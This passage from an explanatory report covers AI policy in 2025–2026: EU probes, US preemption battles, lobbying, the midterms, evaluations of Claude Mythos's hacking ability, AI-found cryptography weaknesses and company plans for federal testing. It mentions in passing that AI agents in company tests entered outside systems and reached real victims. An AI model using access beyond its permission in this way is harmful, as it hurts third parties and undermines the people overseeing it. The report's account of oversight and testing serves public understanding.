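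The Commission found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced a fine or restricted a model under these rules.

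Any case may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies could argue that they meant to run contained tests on their own systems. The Commission could reply that the tests reached real victims, and that Article 55 explicitly requires companies to deal with systemic risks arising from a model's development.

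If the companies' reading prevails, the EU could do little about a dangerous model until its developer put it on the market, even if the developer was already using it to build the next one.

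## The campaign to replace state AI laws with one federal rule

In March 2025, several American AI companies asked the White House to include preemption in its national AI policy, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. At the time, this would mainly have blocked future state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so broad preemption would now also remove the only binding American rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

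### What companies asked for in March 2025

The White House had invited advice on an AI Action Plan and received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI's first proposal was preemption (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, companies could join a federal program on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis, keep officials informed about risks and use government facilities for testing. In return they would get intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier.

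This trade was uneven because states would lose the power to enforce their rules against participating companies, while the companies would offer cooperation that no law required. Such a program would leave the payoffs unchanged in the earlier example of two companies that must either race or slow down. Less than two years before, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could take away a developer's license.

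OpenAI's main argument for preempting state laws was competition with China. It wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that China could benefit from state AI laws because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. The point about enforcement is fair, especially when a Chinese company releases a model that anyone can download. But whether state laws endanger the American lead depends on how much they slow developers down, which OpenAI did not estimate in its case for preemption.

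Anthropic (2025) did not mention preemption. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop national security tests for powerful models, and give its testers access to classified computing systems. It reported that Anthropic's newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. It also predicted that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

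Even so, Anthropic asked for less than it had in 2023, when Amodei wanted a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release. In 2025 the company wrote that testing should become mandatory if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed to be able to gather that evidence.

Both companies cited rivalry with China when they discussed export controls, but Anthropic argued for restricting trade and OpenAI for expanding it. Anthropic asked the government to stop sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip that the existing rules allowed. It also wanted to lower the limit, then about $40 million per order, under which buyers in many other countries could order advanced chips without review. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the most trusted group and end limits on how much computing power countries in that group could buy.

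Google also wanted a national law on frontier models instead of a patchwork of state laws. It complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks, and that the previous administration's export rules burdened American cloud companies. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the federal government to regulate how developers build models, and states to outlaw harmful uses.

Competition with China had replaced catastrophe as OpenAI's main framing. Its chapter on preemption mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction only in parentheses, as examples of risks the government should help companies manage. Anthropic still put biological weapons near the center of its case, but it also wrote of American "dominance" and presented the danger largely as a national security issue. Loss of control had almost disappeared. The closest Anthropic came to raising it was requesting a study of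 the security needed to keep control of "highly agentic models", meaning models that act with little supervision.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees this change as proof that the companies' professed support for regulation in 2023 was fickle. But the companies were still discussing severe risks with the government through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that OpenAI and Google helped to found. Its own submission, *FMF Response* (2025), concentrated on managing the most significant risks to national security. The difference may have more to do with the audience. President Donald Trump had ordered a policy to "enhance America's global dominance" in AI, and OpenAI quoted that order at the top of its submission. The documents are better evidence of what companies thought would persuade this White House than of what they believed.

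The finished plan, published in July 2025, discouraged agencies from giving AI-related funds to states with burdensome AI rules. Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for safety testing but wanted stricter export controls and standards for transparency.

### From a ten-year freeze to a federal bargain

By then Congress had rejected a much stronger form of preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating any federal rules to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, arguing that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze and that Congress should pass a national transparency standard instead.

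Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses, and she then agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a shorter moratorium with exemptions. She abandoned the deal within 24 hours, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

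Republican lawmakers tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025), but could not get preemption into the annual defense bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband funds from states that had them.

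An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its central claim, that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, is strong because an agency can override state law only with authority from Congress, and no statute gives an agency general authority over AI models. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March 2025 submission that preemption would require an act of Congress.

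ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI despite it. Illinois passed its audit requirement that summer. To replace these laws, the administration needed votes in Congress, including from Democrats who would want something in return.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the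 dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The sponsors introduced the part on frontier models separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's requirements, which include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

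In the Senate, members of the Commerce Committee negotiated a bill that went further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called these talks the most likely route to a law in 2026 but found senators divided over how far to go.

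| Proposal | Effect on state laws | New duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Stop states from enforcing most AI laws | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenge laws in court and withhold funds | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Freeze laws on AI development for three years | Audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Replace a patchwork with national standards | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports |
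| Senate Commerce draft, September 2026 | Override state AI laws | A duty of care, with a federal power to block unsafe models |

Supporters of preemption had at first offered nothing in exchange, but they were now considering a power that not even SB 1047 would have given an official. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks could let the industry police itself. The draft included a power to block models, but the government could use it only if it learned that a model was dangerous. If companies ran the tests and decided what to report, officials might rarely have grounds to act.

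OpenAI's position had also changed. It still wanted one federal rule, but by September 2026 it was asking for mandatory evaluations instead of voluntary cooperation.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow.

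### Fifty sets of rules, or none

The best economic argument for preemption is that differing state rules burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that complying with one state's AI rules costs $100,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork. If all fifty states have different rules, the total is $5 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $5 million in revenue would have to spend all of it. The large company might welcome the burden if it kept the startup out of the market.

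The cost depends on how much the laws differ. If all fifty states used the same text and accepted the same report, the startup might pay little more than $100,000, or 2% of its revenue. It would pay even less if the laws exempted small companies.

The cost to startups is a weak objection to the three states' existing frontier AI laws, which largely overlap and exempt smaller developers from most duties. The companies that bear those duties can afford to track the remaining differences.

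The objection is stronger against the other AI laws that states might pass. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills by March 2025, on subjects well beyond frontier safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) noted that federal preemption could eliminate them instantly. The count overstates the burden, since most state bills never become law, but a small company that sells hiring software in many states could still face conflicting duties. That company would need preemption of state rules on hiring software, which has little to do with who should supervise the largest models.

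Two other points support a strong federal role. Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified information, which state agencies generally lack. A law in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, can also affect people in other states who had no vote on it. But Congress could create a federal testing agency and still let states require audits or public disclosure.

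A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling stops them from going further. Companies that want one set of rules need a ceiling, at least for the subjects that the federal law covers. If the ceiling is weaker than the strictest state law, people lose protection at once. If it is just as strict, they lose little protection at first, but states can no longer pass stricter rules in response to new dangers.

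Opponents of preemption fear the weaker version with good reason, because the moratorium would have ended enforcement of state laws without requiring a federal replacement. Congress has considered AI legislation since 2023 without passing a comparable law on frontier safety, so accepting a promise to write the federal rules later would require a great deal of trust. A ten-year moratorium starting in 2025 would have lasted until 2035, years after Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners. Even a three-year freeze is long when companies forecast severe dangers within months or a few years.

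Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described what an adequate federal law might contain. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, Carson (2026) asked for mandatory incident reports, guaranteed access for independent auditors and binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations. He noted that outside investigators had studied OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face only with OpenAI's permission, on its timeline and within limits it chose. State laws already provide for some of these reports and audits, so a federal law that overrode them without providing equivalents would move the country further from what Carson wants.

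The three state laws accept an equivalent federal rule, which could partly resolve the dispute. If Congress passed an equally strict law, developers could often follow one set of rules even without preemption. Preemption would help them most where the federal law was weaker than the state laws. Companies can fairly reply that state officials might disagree about what counts as equivalent, and that a fourth state might not offer the same option. Preemption would give them certainty, but that benefit is much smaller than avoiding the fifty conflicting rulebooks they warn about.

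### Lobbying and campaign money

The developers spent more on lobbying as the dispute grew. In the third quarter of 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Anthropic spent $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, a record for each company. Nvidia spent $1.9 million, up from $80,000 a year earlier, and Meta spent $5.8 million, about $2 million more than the other three combined.

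These totals don't show how much anyone spent on preemption, because companies must disclose the subjects they lobby on but not how much they spend on each. Nvidia, for example, also had a lot at stake in export controls.

Far more money went into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Its main funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer reported that by March 2026 the group had raised more than $50 million to support candidates with policies it called "pro-AI". That is more than 50 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025. Meta financed separate super PACs, according to *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025).

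Anthropic funded the other side, so two leading developers, or people who ran them, were financing opposing campaigns over how strictly to regulate their industry. In February 2026 Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Earle later put its contribution to the fight at $40 million. Carson helped found the Public First network, so his proposals for Congress came from a participant in the fight.

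Leading the Future's first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. This tied its election spending directly to state regulation. A super PAC can influence legislators without defeating many of them, because anyone who drafts a strict AI bill can expect to be targeted as Bores was. The tactic can also backfire. Bores cited the industry's opposition as a reason to vote for him, and the spending drew attention to a state law few voters would otherwise have heard of.

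### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. They took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats, according to Associated Press figures in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed them at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggested that AI was connected to other issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and distrust of wealthy interests.

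WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) called AI a newly prominent issue and listed what candidates of both parties had campaigned on: lost jobs, higher utility bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Voters think they can already see most of these harms, and the list includes neither extinction nor China. Hashim reported that voters also approved more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers. These votes are unusually direct evidence of public opinion, but a person who votes against a data center because of its electricity use may have no view on audits of frontier models.

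Broad federal preemption could override state laws on the subjects that candidates campaigned on. A member of Congress who promised to protect children from chatbots would find it hard to vote for a bill that suspended state laws on chatbots. A narrower bill covering only catastrophic risk from frontier models would avoid that problem.

Hashim expects such a bill in the first few months of 2027, and expects it to require testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argues that members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's money, because Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, while groups that support AI safety won widely. One defeat in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere is weak evidence that the spending failed, but it could still change how legislators behave if they believe the spending failed.

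WilmerHale is more cautious about new laws and more certain about investigations. It predicts hearings and subpoenas on how federal agencies have handled AI, closer scrutiny of how companies test and monitor their models, and a sharp rise in state and federal legislation. It also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Commitments that carried little risk when companies made them in 2023 could become evidence against them.

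Trump remains the main obstacle to a strict federal law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. The seat counts support part of this argument. WilmerHale counted 256 Democrats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races still undecided. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over five Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives.

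But a veto would leave the state laws in place, and Democrats also won most of the races for governor, so companies that want a single national rule would face more states willing to follow Illinois. The longer Congress takes, the more state requirements a federal law would have to match or remove. Developers therefore have a reason to accept a stricter bill now than they would have considered in 2025.

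## Cyber capabilities that companies disclosed to governments in 2026

Until 2026, companies' warnings about catastrophic risk were mostly forecasts. That April, Anthropic announced a model that it would not release to the public because of what the model could already do. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Neither disclosure involved a known victim, but officials could now ask companies to demonstrate a capability instead of debating when it might arrive.

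### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

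If attackers get a model at the same time as software makers, they can exploit flaws before the makers learn of them, write fixes and get users to install them. Anthropic therefore limited access to a group of partners, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair important software first. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before done this for a model it was not selling.

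The UK's AI Security Institute received early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had given AI models the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors without relying on Anthropic's figures. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

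Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tests that required it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In another test, it had to take over a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had done so. A month later, a newer version completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had previously completed, in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

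Long attacks can become feasible quickly because small improvements at each step compound. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of completing the chain would imply a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and raising that rate to 98.4% would double the overall chance to about 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and with only ten attempts the rise from three successes to six could be luck. The newer version's success in the second simulation is better evidence of progress.

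The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The institute's results therefore confirmed much of Anthropic's claim about the model's ability, but did not show how much damage attackers could do with it. That summer, AI agents entered outside companies' systems during tests, which added evidence from real networks.

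### The suspicion that the restriction was marketing

Calling a product too dangerous to sell is also a way to advertise it. Commenters quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked whether the discussion of Mythos was hype, and recalled that OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a much weaker model, while withholding it on safety grounds. In *Mythos or mirage*, written for the security company Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) advised security staff to look past the marketing to the operational burdens such a model brings. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), so both had a reason to impress investors as well as regulators.

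The British tests make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger, but they do not show whether it had to withhold the model, or for how long. On June 9, about nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected users, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*. The delay gave defenders a head start, as Anthropic had intended, but also built up demand. Anthropic gave up sales during the delay, which is some evidence of sincerity, though a short delay before a profitable launch costs a company much less than abandoning a product. OpenAI made a similar choice in September, when it announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

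Others soon issued similarly urgent warnings. In June, intelligence agencies said in a joint statement that "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies told organizations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

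### Voluntary testing and a compulsory shutdown

The Trump administration first expanded the testing that companies had already agreed to. On May 5, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions is useful because a model may refuse to help with an attack even if it is able to. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to fit the administration's priorities, according to the news site MeriTalk. All five agreements are voluntary.

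President Trump planned to sign a broader executive order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The earlier draft would have let companies share models with the government 14 to 90 days before release. In the order he signed on June 2, Trump asks for up to 30 days (Techyes, 2026, *Trump ai executive order*). A commentary by binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement about Mythos.

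Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Officials use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to let the government examine them before release. The developer and the government may also pick trusted partners to receive early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design the details, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026).

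The order binds federal agencies, but developers can refuse to take part. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly gives no authority to require licenses or advance approval for models. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people under existing criminal laws for using AI to break into computers. Because the tests are classified, the public cannot check where officials set the threshold or whether they treat every company alike. Anthropic and OpenAI later asked Congress to make pre-release testing mandatory.

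On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

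Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm calls the restrictions the first known US use of export controls on an AI model in this way. The department ended them on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

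The government could therefore force a model off the market without a new AI law, but it had no public standard for doing so and published no explanation. Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such a process would also make companies more willing to tell officials about dangerous abilities, since the fear of a sudden shutdown gives them less reason to do so. However, no public evidence shows that Anthropic's own disclosures led to the June order.

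### Three sets of cryptography findings

Encryption and digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that should take an attacker impossibly long to solve. Large quantum computers could solve the problems behind many current systems, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" systems based on different mathematics. In 2026, AI companies announced weaknesses in both kinds of system. News reports conflated some of these weaknesses, which have very different consequences.

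| | July 28 | November 30 | December 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | HAWK, a post-quantum signature system, and a reduced version of the AES cipher | The mathematics behind two new post-quantum standards | Some cryptography in current use |
| What is public | The findings | The findings | Neither the methods nor the algorithms affected |
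| Practical danger | None to systems in use | None at present | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies |

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described the HAWK and AES attacks. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explained that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is easy to check because anyone can run the code on a weakened version and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speedup, so experts may have to check the mathematics behind it. Even a computer-checked proof can mislead if the theorem is badly stated.

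The November finding concerns ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic shared its results with outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them two weeks later. Some of those cryptographers, working as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed the work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

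The lattices in these standards consist of components of size *n*, and the number of components depends on a value called the rank. With a fixed rank, the time the new quantum attack needs grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. As a simplified comparison, if an attack takes 2^*n* steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. If it takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, the same change raises the number only from 2^64 to 2^81. Making the components larger would therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

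The simplified formulas leave out factors that make the actual attack require an enormous amount of computation. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks are also impractical but need far less computation. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and increase the rank to get stronger, so the new speedup does not apply to them directly. CIRG expects better versions of the attack but does not know whether they will threaten real systems. It recommended that organizations continue adopting the standards and design systems so that operators can replace an algorithm quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advised organizations to keep to their existing timelines, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography,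 says NCSC*.

### Who learned of the secret findings, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first about the weaknesses in current cryptography and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). American officials told the NCSC through classified channels. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in a post that his company, which handles traffic for many websites, also received a briefing (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

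On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies publicly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA described a "significant threat" and urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

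Both claims can be true, because a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still be urgent for an embassy, though not for someone checking a bank balance. The NSA was considering the discoveries together with the danger from quantum computers, and warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to decrypt later. If an embassy needs three years to replace its encryption and wants its messages to stay secret for ten, a message it sends just before the switch must withstand attacks until thirteen years from now.

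The announcement came two days after Anthropic published the lattice work, and the agencies did not say whether the two were connected. This confusion was dangerous because readers who mixed them up might have delayed adopting the standards that the NSA was recommending. On December 3, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was separate, new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not say which algorithms it affected and referred questions about who had found it to the NSA. Two days later, the companies identified themselves and wrote that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

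Both countries could respond with policies they already had. A separate executive order had already moved the mandatory deadline for the US government's transition from 2035 to 2030, and new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The NCSC kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse warned that its timelines "aren't optional". Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details of what they found, moved their own transition up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

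### The problem of being outside the circle

Telling a few trusted parties first works only if someone besides the company can check its account. With Mythos Preview, British testers ran the model and published their results. Outsiders have less evidence for the cryptography findings. Whitehouse's statement means a second government's experts consider the discovery valid, but he did not explain how they had checked it. A country without its own cryptographers, or without access to American secrets, has to trust two companies and their government partners.

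Whoever a company tells first about a weakness gains an advantage. The NSA protects American systems, but it also intercepts foreign communications, so it could exploit the weakness against countries that have not yet heard of it. There is no public evidence that it has done so here. If a company told every government at once, some of them would use the weakness to attack others, and more people could leak the details. There is no published rule on whom a company should tell first or how long officials may keep a discovery secret.

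Secrecy may not last long. The companies pointed out that AI laboratories also exist outside the United States, and two of the companies separately found weaknesses within months. They did not say whether these were the same weaknesses, but if they were, others with similar models could probably find them too.

Secrecy does less harm here than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because companies can already switch to post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with their present systems. But a company that can afford to replace only some of its equipment this year needs to know which algorithms are weakest. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds, was affected. The December 5 statement did not confirm that, so Bitcoin owners, for example, could not be sure whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind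 their signatures was safe.

Access to the models raises a similar problem. Glasswing partners could repair their own software early, which helps everyone who uses that software but not a hospital abroad that relies on custom programs. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos in June, foreign organizations that wanted to use them for defense depended on a decision they could not see or appeal.

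To tell outsiders more without revealing how to carry out an attack, CIRG asked AI laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. These reports would help a government or company choose which systems to rely on next, even if it had not been told about the weaknesses in its current ones.

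## Three company plans for federal testing of frontier models

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for how the government should test frontier models. Anthropic published its own on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a third on July 14. All three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models, but they disagreed about who should do the testing and whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

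Hassabis called the June restrictions "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after tests and negotiations with the Commerce Department.

### What each plan would do

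OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the main role in testing to CAISI, the Commerce Department center that already tests models from companies that volunteer. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, expert staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

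Large developers would also hire auditors each year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine what pre-release tests can miss, such as how a company uses its unreleased models. Federal law would then override state laws on the same risks. In March 2025, OpenAI had offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange for similar protection from state laws. Altman also proposed a US-led international forum in the *Financial Times* on July 1. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) treats that proposal as his plan, but the June blueprint is the one that explains how federal testing would work.

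Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal with Amodei's June essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending threshold would cover well-funded startups with low sales, which the state laws miss. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the models, question the company and publish a review.

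A government agency could act if the developer had not completed the required reports or evaluations, or if the evaluator was biased, was unqualified, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

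The proposal is softer than the essay. In the essay, Amodei wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards. The proposal presents this power as a range of options and says legislators could begin with "a lighter-touch model". It also does not clearly require the outside evaluation to finish before release, so the evaluator might review a model that people already use.

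Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. The AI industry would pay most of the body's costs. The body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), which it would update regularly. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

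| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
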